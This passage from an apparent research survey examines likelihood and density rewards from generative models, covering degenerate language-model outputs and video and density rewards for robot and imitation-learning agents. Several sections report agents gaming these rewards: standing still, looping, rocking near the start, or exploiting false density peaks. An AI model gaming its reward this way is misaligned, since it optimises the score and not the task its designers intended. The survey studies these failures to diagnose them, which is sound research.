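The mode can be an output that almost never occurs, even when the model is exactly right, as with the row of 1,000 heads. Yoshida and colleagues show that a very small amount of bad data can make the mode a bad output. Suppose a prompt has N equally likely good answers, but with probability ε the dataset contains one of 10 bad answers instead. Each good answer then has probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, the mode is a good translation as long as ε is below 1/3. A scientific abstract might have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, and then the mode is good only if ε is below 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model produces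 a bad abstract once in a trillion samples, but still assigns each bad abstract a higher probability than any good one.

This fits the pattern of empty replies, which are most common for long sentences and open-ended prompts. Yoshida and colleagues found that a translation model's probability for the empty string fell as sentences got longer, but more slowly than its probability for any particular good translation.

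Another kind of noise makes the most likely output better than a typical sample. In a collection of 100-word stories where each word has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake, the average story has ten mistakes and the most likely story has none. Raising likelihood can therefore improve quality at first and then harm it, as in the ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected.

People may also avoid writing the most likely text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a text with the most probable word at every step carries almost no information.

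A bell curve in many dimensions illustrates why this happens with images. Its density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √D standard deviations away, where D is the number of dimensions, as Le Lan and Dinh note. For a 3,072-value image, that is about 55 standard deviations, and the centre is the average image, which has no detail. Nalisnick and colleagues give a similar explanation for the house numbers, whose pixels have about the same average as those of the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so the images lie nearer the centre.

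Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by adding very faint noise to the house numbers. The variance of the pixels rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the photographs' 0.06262, yet the house numbers now scored lower than the photographs. So variance can't be the whole explanation. The noise had also made each pixel harder to predict from its neighbours, which seems to matter much more.

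### When the model is wrong

The other possible cause is that the trained model has not learned the distribution correctly, especially where it had no training data. To tell the two causes apart, Pipis and colleagues built a task where it is known what a perfect model would do. A walker goes from a start point to a junction with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. In the training data, the walker moves a step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect model that always takes the most probable step would walk straight to the goal.

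The trained network could not learn which path was correct. A learner that can't tell the paths apart spreads the 0.7 probability evenly over all five, giving each 0.14. Jumping back then becomes the most probable step, so the walker loops. With greedy decoding, the network reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. On shorter paths, which it could learn, the looping almost disappeared.

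The looping depends on greedy decoding. Even under the flawed model, each trip to the junction and back multiplies the probability of the walk by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so an agent rewarded with the total likelihood would do better to pick a path at once. This changes when each repetition makes the next more likely. Pipis and colleagues added to the training data some walks that only looped, at a rate of one in a thousand. The probability of jumping back then climbed towards 1 as a loop went on, until further loops barely lowered the total likelihood.

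Their tests of real models also point to errors. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from reasoning written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. Under greedy decoding, it looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. A perfect copy would have looped as rarely as QwQ-32B. The data used to fine-tune Alpaca and Guanaco contained only full replies, so a perfect model of those data would never rate an empty reply highest. For the base LLaMA model and the translation models, either cause is possible.

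Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, argue that the usual training objective leads models to give repeated text too much probability. They added a penalty on repeats during training and got less repetitive text from the same greedy and beam searches, without making the model worse at predicting human text. This result is weaker evidence than the walking task, because the penalty would reduce repeats whether or not the original model gave them too much probability.

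In the clearest test for images, Lu and colleagues retrained three models (iGPT, Glow and PixelCNN++) on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest density, which are the busiest ones. A perfect model of those images would give almost no density to simple ones. The retrained models still ranked simple images highest, and their rankings had correlations of 0.80 to 1.00 with those of the original models. iGPT and Glow kept much the same ranking even after training on a single busy image, but PixelCNN++ (correlation 0.13) favoured images that resembled its training image. Before training, iGPT and PixelCNN++ showed no preference for simple images, so their preference came from training, even though the training images were complex.

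Researchers still disagree about whether the high scores for house numbers are errors. Le Lan and Dinh describe the rival view that photographs and house numbers never overlap, so a perfect model of one would give the other zero density and any high score must be an error. They reply that even the slightest noise in the data makes the two overlap, and that a perfect model could then rank images in the same surprising way. This matters for rewards because a better scoring model would correct errors but would still rate the rare bad abstract above the good ones.

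### The most likely value depends on the units

For continuous quantities, even a perfect model has no single most likely value. Suppose the time people take to pick up a cup, in seconds, follows a log-normal distribution with μ = 0 and σ = 1, meaning that its logarithm follows a standard bell curve. Measured in seconds, the density peaks at e⁻¹ = 0.37 seconds. On the log scale it peaks at 0, which is 1 second. The conversion, which Le Lan and Dinh use throughout their argument, is

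p(y) = p(x) × |dx/dy|

and for y = log x the last factor is x itself. It raises the log-density of longer times relative to shorter ones:

| Time | Log-density per second | Log-density per unit of log-time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 seconds | −0.42 | −1.42 |
| 1 second | −0.92 | −0.92 |

A robot rewarded with the first density would grab the cup in 0.37 seconds, and one rewarded with the second would take one second, although both models describe the same people equally well. The probability of any given interval, such as 0.9 to 1.1 seconds, is the same on both scales. But the first scale treats intervals as equally wide when their endpoints differ by the same number of seconds, and the second when their endpoints have the same ratio.

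The choice of coordinates also matters inside Glow, which converts an image into internal coordinates, computes its density there, and multiplies by a conversion factor to get the density in pixels. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the house numbers had a lower density than the photographs in the internal coordinates, and that the conversion factor reversed the order. But when they built a version in which this factor is the same for every image, the house numbers still had the higher density, so the choice of coordinates does not fully explain the result.

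One remedy is to score the ratio of two densities, since the conversion factor cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend this for detecting anomalies, but someone has to choose the second density. For an agent, an entropy bonus at full weight also cancels the factor, because it subtracts the log-density of the agent's own behaviour in the same coordinates. At any other weight, the factor does not cancel completely and the optimum still depends on the units.

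Le Lan and Dinh point out that the probabilities of text depend on what counts as a separate item. If a model gives "No" a probability of 40%, "Yes" 35% and "Yes, it is" 25%, the most likely reply is "No", even though the two replies that mean yes add up to 60%.

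## What did agents learn from the likelihood of video models?

Agents rewarded with a video model's likelihood, plus a bonus for exploring, have learned to control simulated bodies and play Atari games nearly as well as the experts in the videos. Results with robot arms are mixed. Some agents learned to stand still, and in later tests, adding the likelihood reward to the task's own reward lowered success rates. Several newer methods still learn from videos of experts but reward progress or movement in the right direction rather than probable frames.

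### VIPER on 28 tasks

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where an agent controls a simple simulated body, seven Atari games, and six robot-arm tasks from the RLBench benchmark. To get expert videos for the control tasks and games, they trained agents on the true rewards, ran 1,000 episodes of each task, and kept the best 50 per control task and the best 100 per game. For the robot arm, a motion planner with full knowledge of the scene produced 100 demonstrations of each task.

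An encoder compressed every 64 × 64-pixel frame into a grid of 64 or 256 codes. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then learned to predict the codes from earlier frames and, in most cases, a label naming the task. This video model stayed fixed while the agents learned. The agents saw only pixels, and at each step they received

reward = log p(next frame | recent frames) + β × exploration bonus

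VIPER uses an exploration bonus as a proxy for the entropy of whole episodes. The bonus comes from either Plan2Explore, which rewards the agent for trying things on which several learned predictors disagree, or random network distillation (RND), which rewards it for reaching frames unlike those it has seen before. Neither bonus measures entropy, and both tend to shrink as the agent's surroundings become familiar, whereas an entropy bonus lasts as long as behaviour varies. Late in training, the agent's reward may therefore be close to the likelihood alone.

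Before training any agents, Escontrela and colleagues checked that the reward was high for expert episodes and low for random ones, and that it rose with the true reward across 40 episodes. This is an easy test because an agent in training can find behaviour that is neither expert nor random.

VIPER was then compared with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a form of adversarial imitation learning, and with a "task oracle", an agent trained on the true reward. On the control tasks, VIPER came close to the oracle, even though the oracle had a detailed reward and access to the exact state of the simulation. AMP did worse than VIPER, and much worse still when its expert videos covered all the tasks at once. On Atari, VIPER again beat AMP and approached the oracle.

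On the robot-arm tasks, VIPER beat the oracle. The true reward in these tasks arrives only after a long series of correct actions, while the likelihood reward arrives at every step. The result therefore shows that agents can learn better from likelihood than from a very rare reward, but not that likelihood describes the task well.

Escontrela and colleagues also trained a video model on 23 tasks performed by one make of robot arm and 30 performed by another, with 20 tasks in common. They then tested the reward on a combination missing from the training videos, the second arm doing a saucepan task. The model still gave expert videos of that combination higher likelihood than random movements, and an agent learned the task from the model's reward.

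### Why some agents stood still or played erratically

On the control tasks, setting β to zero made the agents' behaviour collapse, and raising it improved their performance. An agent heading for the mode would collapse in this way, but so would one that found a passable behaviour early and never tried anything better, a danger Escontrela and colleagues also mention. The exploration bonus counteracts both problems, so the experiment can't separate them. It would help to compare the likelihood of the collapsed behaviour with that of the expert videos. If the collapsed behaviour scores higher, the agent was heading for the mode, and if it scores lower, the agent stopped exploring too early.

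The robot arms that hardly moved at full frame rate are a clearer case of an agent following the mode one step at a time, with the most likely next frame chosen at each step. Suppose every demonstration starts with exactly ten still frames, after which the arm keeps moving, and the video model predicts each frame from the previous three. After three still frames in a row, the next frame is still seven times out of eight. A model that has learned this perfectly gives a motionless arm a log-likelihood reward of −0.13 per frame throughout the episode, or about −13 over 100 frames. A model that conditioned on the whole episode would give an eleventh still frame a probability of zero.

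This example also suggests why keeping every fourth frame helped. Three still frames now span nine frames of the original video, and the next kept frame always shows movement. With the same three-frame memory, the model therefore gives continued stillness a probability of zero. Escontrela and colleagues found that a longer memory improved results up to a point. They note that with no memory at all, the agent would look for the most probable single frame and stay there.

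Many agents also stood still when Escontrela and colleagues replaced the video model with one based on BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), but here the cause was a limitation of the model. BYOL makes a single prediction of a compressed description of the coming frames, without probabilities, and the agent's reward was the negative of the prediction error. The fixed poses earned a high reward. If experts swing a leg one unit forward half the time and one unit back the other half, the single prediction with the lowest average squared error is no movement. Either expert movement then has an error of 1, while standing still has an error of 0. A probabilistic model could have given standing still a probability near zero.

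The trouble in Pong came from unfamiliar data. In the expert videos used to train the video model, the opponent never scores, so its score is always zero. When an opponent scored against a learning agent, the screen showed a digit that had never appeared there in the training videos, and the agent began to play erratically. Covering the scoreboard when training the video model made the agents generally more stable. The unfamiliar digit must have made the reward vary in ways unrelated to good play, and Escontrela and colleagues describe the reward as noisier. If the digit had only lowered the reward by the same amount on every later frame, the best moves would have stayed the best, except that finishing the game sooner might have become attractive.

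The problem extends beyond scoreboards. Maps of the model's predictions show low likelihood around the ball when an agent plays at random, because the model's training videos don't show what follows a bad shot. An agent early in training spends most of its time in such situations, where the model's estimates are least reliable.

Two other problems were ordinary model errors. When the encoder used too few codes, it could leave out small objects such as the ball in Breakout, so the reward could not depend on them. Agents trained with MaskGIT, a model that predicts many codes in parallel, performed much worse than those trained with the standard model, possibly because MaskGIT's likelihood estimates were noisier.

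### Rewarding certainty

Huang and colleagues built Diffusion Reward partly to address another problem with unfamiliar data. On seven robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another simulated benchmark, they scored expert videos from the model's training set and new expert videos that were equally good. The log-likelihood was clearly lower for the new ones. An agent that solves a task well, but slightly differently from the training videos, would therefore lose reward. They trained the model on only 20 videos per task, so some of this drop may come from the model memorising its examples.

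When the same videos were scored by the model's certainty, the new expert videos did almost as well as the old ones. To measure certainty, Diffusion Reward takes the last two frames and has a diffusion model generate the next one from random noise. It then estimates the log-probability of the generated frame, not of the frame the agent produces next. The generated continuations have an average similarity to one another of 0.94 (1 means identical) in expert episodes, 0.90 when a quarter of the actions are random and 0.83 when all of them are.

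The agents in the experiments received more than this:

reward = 0.05 × certainty + 0.95 × novelty bonus + 1 for completing the task

The novelty bonus is RND. Huang and colleagues removed it for one task, turning a pen in a robot hand, because it could lead the hand to drop the pen. The terms of the reward can differ in scale, so their weights do not give each term's share of it.

The combination's success rate was 38% better than that of the best competing method on the seven Meta-World tasks, and 35% better on three tasks with a dexterous hand. All the competitors also received the reward for completing the task. VIPER did worse than AMP, and worse than agents that had only the novelty bonus and the task reward. Rescaling VIPER's log-likelihoods improved its results, which suggests that they had been large enough to outweigh the novelty bonus, but VIPER still did worse than Diffusion Reward.

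To see what made the difference, Huang and colleagues tried both rewards with both kinds of video model on two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. Certainty worked better than likelihood, and the diffusion model worked better than the transformer. But the certainty reward is random, since it depends on one randomly generated frame. Removing the randomness reduced performance about as much as switching to likelihood did. Part of the certainty reward's advantage may therefore come from noise that keeps agents exploring.

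Diffusion Reward deliberately favours predictable situations, a preference that Escontrela and colleagues list as a risk of VIPER. It treats certainty as a sign of familiarity, which relies on the model's predictions being certain only in situations familiar from expert videos. This can fail in two ways. An expert about to choose between two handles is in a familiar situation with an uncertain future, and if the two possible next frames are equally probable, the certainty reward is −0.69. An arm resting at its starting position is also in a familiar situation, but its future is highly predictable, so its reward is close to the maximum of zero and certainty alone would favour resting.

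The other two terms, the task reward and the novelty bonus, seem to get the agents moving. Without the task reward, performance fell sharply overall on the two hand tasks. It held up better on opening the door, where reaching a new state partly overlaps with completing the task. Performance also dropped when the novelty bonus had too little weight, which Huang and colleagues attribute to agents getting stuck. The evidence therefore supports using certainty to keep exploration near expert behaviour, but not to replace the task reward.

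### Later comparisons

Several later papers compare these rewards with newer ones. The most direct comparison is in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents on 12 Meta-World tasks and four from ManiSkill, another robot-arm benchmark. All agents used the same learning algorithm and exploration method and received the benchmark's reward for success. All but one group also received a learned reward. The learned rewards include those from ReWiND, a model that estimates how much of the task is complete, and DiTaR, the method the paper proposes.

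| Learned reward | Final success, Meta-World | Final success, ManiSkill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

On both benchmarks, agents did better with no learned reward than with VIPER or Diffusion Reward. Those two methods also ranked in the opposite order to the one Huang and colleagues found. Each team ran its competitors' methods itself and reported that its own worked best, so neither ranking is neutral. Differences in how the reward terms were weighted may explain much of the disagreement, given how much Diffusion Reward depended on its novelty bonus. Even so, a reward that can help or harm depending on its weight is hard to use on a new task, where nobody knows the right weight.

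Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, also tested Diffusion Reward on control tasks with distracting backgrounds. A one-legged robot learning to stand scored 776 with Diffusion Reward and 646 with the ordinary task reward, but a two-legged robot learning to walk scored only 28 with Diffusion Reward, compared with 640. A preference for predictable situations could explain the difference, since it would help with standing and hinder walking, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

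Likelihood rewards have continued to work well on the control tasks where VIPER first succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) extends VIPER to expert videos that look different from what the agent sees, by translating images between the two styles. Its agents received only the likelihood-based reward and got higher returns than the alternatives on most tasks. Plain VIPER also did reasonably well when only the colours differed, while two adversarial methods did poorly.

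The robot-arm results may differ because a few pixels can separate a success from a failure, and those pixels have little effect on the likelihood of the frame. In a robot-arm video, most of the picture never changes, the arm may pause, and success can depend on whether the gripper is touching a small object. In many other control tasks, the whole body moves constantly, so an agent that produces expert-like frames is also performing well.

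Likelihood can also supplement direct copying. In *Overcoming Knowledge Barriers*, Zhang, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2024) trained agents to infer and copy the actions in expert videos. They had only 10 or 50 demonstrations per task, and copying gives no guidance in situations the demonstrations don't cover. They therefore added VIPER's reward, which can score any situation the agent reaches, to the objective with a weight of 0.1. The method learned faster and reached better final performance on 15 control and robot-arm tasks. It also let the agent gather new experience to improve its model of the environment, so not all of the gain came from the likelihood reward.

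### From probable frames to progress

According to Li and colleagues, the trouble with likelihood and certainty is that an absolute score does not indicate whether the agent is getting anywhere. DiTaR still trains a generative model on videos of tasks, and measures how closely each short stretch of the agent's behaviour matches the model's prediction. But it rewards the change in that match rather than the match itself. If φ is the match score and each step is compared with the one before, the rewards over an episode add up to

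(φ₁ − φ₀) + (φ₂ − φ₁) + … + (φ_T − φ_{T−1}) = φ_T − φ₀

The intermediate scores cancel, so an agent cannot accumulate reward by staying in a situation that matches well. With a likelihood reward, the agent gains or loses at every step, and over a long episode the total can outweigh the reward for success. Unlike VIPER, DiTaR also tries to remove irrelevant details such as lighting from the video before scoring it, and it learns from a much broader collection of robot videos. Because of these other advantages, the table can't show how much of DiTaR's success comes from rewarding change.

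*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) rewards progress without modelling the probability of frames. Its network takes two frames from an expert video and predicts how far apart they are in time, as a fraction of the video's length. The prediction is positive if the second frame comes later and negative if it comes earlier. During training, the agent's reward is the predicted distance from its previous frame to its current one. An agent should get about zero for standing still and a negative reward for undoing its work.

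With 100 expert videos per task and a reward for success, TimeRewarder achieved nearly perfect success on nine of ten Meta-World tasks within 200,000 steps. When Liu and colleagues removed the success reward, no agent succeeded within the same number of steps, although agents completed parts of the tasks. Back-and-forth movements also cause problems for TimeRewarder, because the same image can appear both early and late in a video. Liu and colleagues describe VIPER as prone to reward hacking, but they did not test this criticism or compare TimeRewarder with VIPER or Diffusion Reward.

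Wang and colleagues instead use a video model to generate a target. Their method, GenReward, gives a task description and a starting image to a large video generator, which produces a video of the task being done. One part of the reward measures how similar the agent's recent frames are to this video, after an encoder has compressed both. Another part takes the frame that best fits the task description and estimates how likely the agent's current action is to lead to it. A third part is the task's own reward. *TeViR* (2025) similarly compares the agent's observations with video generated from text.

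On three Meta-World tasks, the average returns were 582, 822 and 814 with GenReward, compared with 193, 398 and 154 with the benchmark's detailed hand-written reward. An agent no longer benefits from a still scene just because it is probable, but it depends on the generated video being right. Wang and colleagues tested this dependence with videos in which objects jumped from place to place. On a pick-and-place task, the return fell from 796 with normal videos to 574 with the faulty ones, still above the 454 from the hand-written reward. In another generated video, of a hand picking up an apple, the frame chosen as the goal did not show a complete grasp.

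### Comparing the motion made with the motion predicted

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, designed a reward that penalises standing still directly. Their model learns from successful demonstrations by people and robots. Given the task and the most recent frames, it predicts what the scene should look like half a second later. Both the prediction and the actual outcome are lists of numbers that an encoder computes from an image, so the change from the starting image has a direction and a size. The reward compares the two changes:

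reward = c × m − 0.3 × (1 − m)

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The size agreement m is the size of the smaller change divided by the size of the larger one.

| Actual change, compared with the predicted one | c | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction and size | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
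| Same direction, half or twice the size | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Unrelated direction, same size | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Opposite direction, same size | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |

Standing still scores worse than moving in an unrelated direction. The formula is less reliable when the demonstrator would also have paused, because the predicted change is then close to zero and its direction is mostly noise. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues prove that small errors in the prediction cause only small errors in the reward, but their proof assumes the predicted change stays above some minimum size.

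In a test for reward hacking, agents trained to close a drawer and a microwave in simulation, with rewards from either Dream2Reward or Robo-Dopamine, a model that estimates progress. They never received the true reward for success. Agents trained with Dream2Reward came close to full success on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither. Over the last quarter of training on the microwave task, the average reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, differed from the true success rate by 0.001 for Dream2Reward and 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine. In the 20% of evaluations with the highest rewards, agents succeeded 100% of the time with Dream2Reward and 0.5% of the time with Robo-Dopamine. This is strong evidence against Robo-Dopamine on the microwave task, but the comparison did not include VIPER.

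On a real robot, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used the rewards to improve a policy from recorded attempts alone. The policy succeeded in 69 of 200 trials with Dream2Reward, 56 with Robometer (another progress model) and 34 with no reward model. The lead over Robometer could be due to chance.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues came closest to testing likelihood with recordings of 234 successful and 166 failed attempts at real-robot tasks. Given a random success and a random failure, Dream2Reward scores the success higher 95% of the time. When they instead scored each attempt by how well the same trained network could remove noise from it, a quantity closely related to a diffusion model's likelihood bound, the success scored higher 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The average across the separate tasks was 27%, so within a task this score usually ranked the failure above the success. Many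 of the failures ended with the robot stalling or dropping something, and a stalled scene is easy to predict.

However, all the failures came from a robot policy, while 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations. A score could therefore look good at detecting failure merely because it was higher for human control, or look bad at it because the policy's movements were more predictable.

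## What do imitation learners take from a density model of expert behaviour?

An imitation learner can use a density model as a fixed reward based on how common each situation is in an expert's behaviour. Simulated robots trained with this kind of reward and a bonus for variety have matched an expert after a single demonstration. The same kind of reward has also left agents rocking back and forth near their starting point, and it tends to make their behaviour less varied than the expert's.

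### Copying actions, seeking familiar states or fooling a classifier

Demonstrations in this field are often lists of numbers rather than video, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints at each moment, sometimes with the expert's motor commands. The most direct way to use them is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. Mistakes accumulate because one wrong action can put the agent in a state the demonstrations don't cover, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that spoils the rest of the episode, an agent loses on average about 5 steps of a 100-step task but 20 steps of a 200-step task. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that the worst-case shortfall also grows with the square of the number of steps.

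A density model estimates how often the expert is in each combination of state and action (the expert's occupancy measure), and the agent's reward at each step is the logarithm of that estimate. The agent practises by reinforcement learning, so it can learn which actions return it to the expert's usual states after a mistake. The drawback is that it needs an environment to practise in, usually a simulator.

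Adversarial imitation also requires practice but uses a classifier instead of a density model. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network D estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets a reward for fooling the classifier, which then trains on the agent's new behaviour. AMP, the method that VIPER outperformed, applies the idea to pairs of successive states and so doesn't need the expert's actions. For the best possible classifier, trained on equal amounts of data from each side,

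log D − log(1 − D) = log p_expert − log p_agent

The agent's reward, the left-hand side, is therefore a ratio of two densities. If the agent overuses one of the expert's movements, p_agent rises for that movement and the reward falls. A reward from a fixed density model doesn't fall in this way, so it needs a separate entropy bonus.

The correction makes training less stable. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) point out that the reward keeps changing as the classifier retrains. They also note that a classifier that separates expert and agent perfectly gives all the agent's attempts nearly the same low score. In one walking task, an agent trained with AMP learned to walk, but its performance fluctuated during training and at times got much worse.

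### One demonstration and two density models

In Neural Density Imitation (NDI), Kim and colleagues tried two kinds of density model. The first, an autoregressive model, predicts each number describing a state and action as a mixture of bell curves. The second is an energy-based model, a network that outputs one number, the energy, for each state and action. The density is proportional to e^(−energy), so common behaviour has low energy. Computing the constant of proportionality would require an integral over all possible states and actions. Kim and colleagues avoided this by training the network to match the slope of the log-density, which doesn't depend on the constant.

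The bonus for variety comes from Kim and colleagues' lower bound on the entropy of the agent's occupancy measure:

H(occupancy) ≥ H(first state) + (1 + γ) H(actions) + γ Σ γᵗ I(sₜ; sₜ₊₁)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1, and I is mutual information, which measures how much the current state helps predict the next. Mutual information is high when successive states are closely related but states vary a lot overall. In practice, the agent gets a bonus when its next state is close to its current one and both are far from where its other attempts were at about the same time.

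Each learner received one demonstration of each of five simulated running tasks. The table gives average returns under the true reward, which the learners never saw:

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,567 | 4,142 | 5,006 | 4,362 | 5,417 |
| NDI, energy-based | 3,458 | 4,511 | 5,061 | 4,293 | 5,305 |
| NDI, autoregressive | 3,288 | 4,119 | 4,518 | 555 | 6,088 |
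| GAIL | 3,261 | 3,017 | 3,957 | 2,299 | 204 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,432 | 2,674 | 1,691 | 1,425 | 353 |

The energy-based version roughly matched the expert on every task. The autoregressive version failed on Ant, a four-legged robot, because the agents exploited the reward by converging to false peaks in the density.

A likelihood reward suits running tasks because the true reward depends mainly on forward speed, and an expert runner is moving forward nearly all the time. Kim and colleagues found that the energy-based model's log-density rose with forward speed on four of the five tasks, even for randomly chosen states and actions.

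### Running faster than the expert

Kim and colleagues then varied the weight on the mutual-information bonus. They measured imitation by the KL divergence between the agent's and the expert's choices of actions, scaled so that a random policy scores 1.

| Weight on the bonus | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah divergence | Ant return | Ant divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5,697 | 0.32 | 4,158 | 0.51 |
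| 0.005 | 4,511 | 0.17 | 4,293 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 103 | 1.41 | −1,021 | 2.41 |

The cheetah ran faster than the expert but imitated it less closely when the bonus was almost removed. When the bonus was too large, the agents sought variety and neglected everything else. The separate bonus for varied actions remained even at the smallest weight, so the experiment doesn't show what likelihood alone would do.

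Kim and colleagues attribute the extra speed to the agent concentrating on the mode of the expert's behaviour. This can beat the expert's average, which includes slow starts and stumbles that the mode leaves out. But the agent's return was 38% above the expert's, and the expert's returns varied by only about 3%, which suggests that the expert seldom stumbled. Another possibility is that the learned density kept rising beyond the speeds in the demonstrations, and the agent followed it. That would be a model error, like the false peaks on Ant, but one that happened to make the agent run better.

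### When the sign of the reward does the work

Kim and colleagues leave the constant in the energy-based model undetermined. In Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, that constant can bias the agent towards prolonging or ending the episode.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with a constant reward. They took a common adversarial reward, −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action. The agent therefore received 0.69 at every step and nothing after a fall. Without demonstrations or a trained classifier, it still reached a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved. A good score on a task where a fall ends the reward is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward contains much information about the expert.

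An always-positive reward does harm when the expert finishes quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal. An agent can instead go back to the first state once before finishing. With a classifier trained on this behaviour, the step to the second state earns 0.69, the step back about 0, and the final step 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the direct route earns 0.69 + 1.09 = 1.78, while the detour earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.68 + 1.07 = 2.44. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, agents trained with this reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

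The alternative reward log D is always negative, so it encourages agents to end episodes early. Even log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign, is mostly negative early in training, when the classifier can easily distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's.

Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent stays in forever, and letting the classifier learn a reward for it. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, being in this state earns a high reward, and if the expert never falls, being in it after a fall earns a low one. With this change, agents quickly learned the block task. A density model could score the state in the same way, but only if researchers included the state in its training data.

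### Smoother rewards

*Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2021) also trains an energy-based model on expert data and then keeps it fixed. Its entropy bonus covers only the agent's actions. In the first test, with four demonstrations per task from imperfect experts, the method did better than GAIL and the other methods on four of five tasks. On one of those four, balancing a double pendulum, the agent's average return was 8,988 and the expert's was 6,129. The expert's returns had a standard deviation of 3,491, so it probably let the pendulum fall in some episodes. Following the expert's most common behaviour would avoid those failures, which is a more straightforward way to surpass an expert than running at speeds it never reached.

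When the experts were strong, the energy reward did worse than adversarial methods on the harder tasks. On Walker it scored 3,027, against 4,093 for GAIL and 4,807 for the expert. Liu, He and colleagues blame an inaccurate density model, and add that adversarial methods can keep improving their rewards during training. They also found that a half-trained energy model sometimes worked better than a fully trained one. A well-trained model gives high reward only in a narrow region around the demonstrations, so an agent that starts outside it gets little guidance on which way to go.

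Diwan and colleagues' NEAR tackles this problem by training a network on pairs of successive expert states with different amounts of random noise added, so that the slope of the network's output points from each noisy pair back towards the original. Adding a lot of noise gives the resulting reward a useful slope even far from the expert's behaviour, while adding little makes it more precise but less reliable at a distance. The agent starts training with the noisiest version of the reward and moves to a less noisy one when its average return has risen by a set percentage, or back a level if the return falls by that percentage.

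The rewards at different noise levels differ only in scale, because Diwan and colleagues compute each one by dividing the output of a single shared network by the amount of noise. Moving to a lower level therefore widens the gaps between scores but never changes which of two movements scores higher. The wider gaps can still affect what the agent learns, because a later step compresses large rewards. The unchanged ranking may explain why switching levels made almost no difference to walking and running. Switching did help with balancing in a martial-arts crane pose, where the average error was 0.94 with switching and 1.38 at a single fixed level.

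They compared NEAR with AMP on recorded human movements, measuring how far the simulated body's pose was from the recording:

| Movement | Recordings | NEAR error | AMP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy-style walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR did about as well as AMP when there were many recordings and clearly worse with only one. On four of the six tasks, NEAR's movements were closer to the expert's in smoothness than AMP's. Diwan and colleagues attribute the weakness with single recordings to NEAR having to model the whole distribution, while AMP only has to tell two sets of movements apart. That explanation is hard to reconcile with NDI's success from one demonstration, although NDI's demonstrations included the expert's actions and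 came from simulated agents with the same body as the learner.

Diwan and colleagues report two other failures. The reward often dropped when training moved to a lower noise level, especially late in training. Agents also tended to settle for poor behaviour if the recordings contained movements in both directions. For example, if an expert moves an arm from A to B as often as from B to A, an agent can rock between the two forever, and each step will look typical of the expert. Liu, He and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simple path-following task, where a dot moved back and forth near the start until they added a reward for moving along the path.

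### Scoring actions within a state

In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) try to recover a reward from a policy that copies expert actions. Given the current state, a diffusion policy starts with a random action and removes noise step by step until the action resembles something the expert would do. Their method, EnergyFlow, computes the denoising direction from the slope of an energy function, so the trained policy also scores every action.

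If the expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is an action's long-term value and α sets how random the expert is, then

log π_expert(action | state) = Q(state, action)/α − log Z(state)

The last term makes the probabilities sum to 1 and depends only on the state. Because the denoising direction is a slope with respect to the action, it gives no information about terms that depend only on the state. The energy can therefore rank actions within a state, but comparisons between states are arbitrary.

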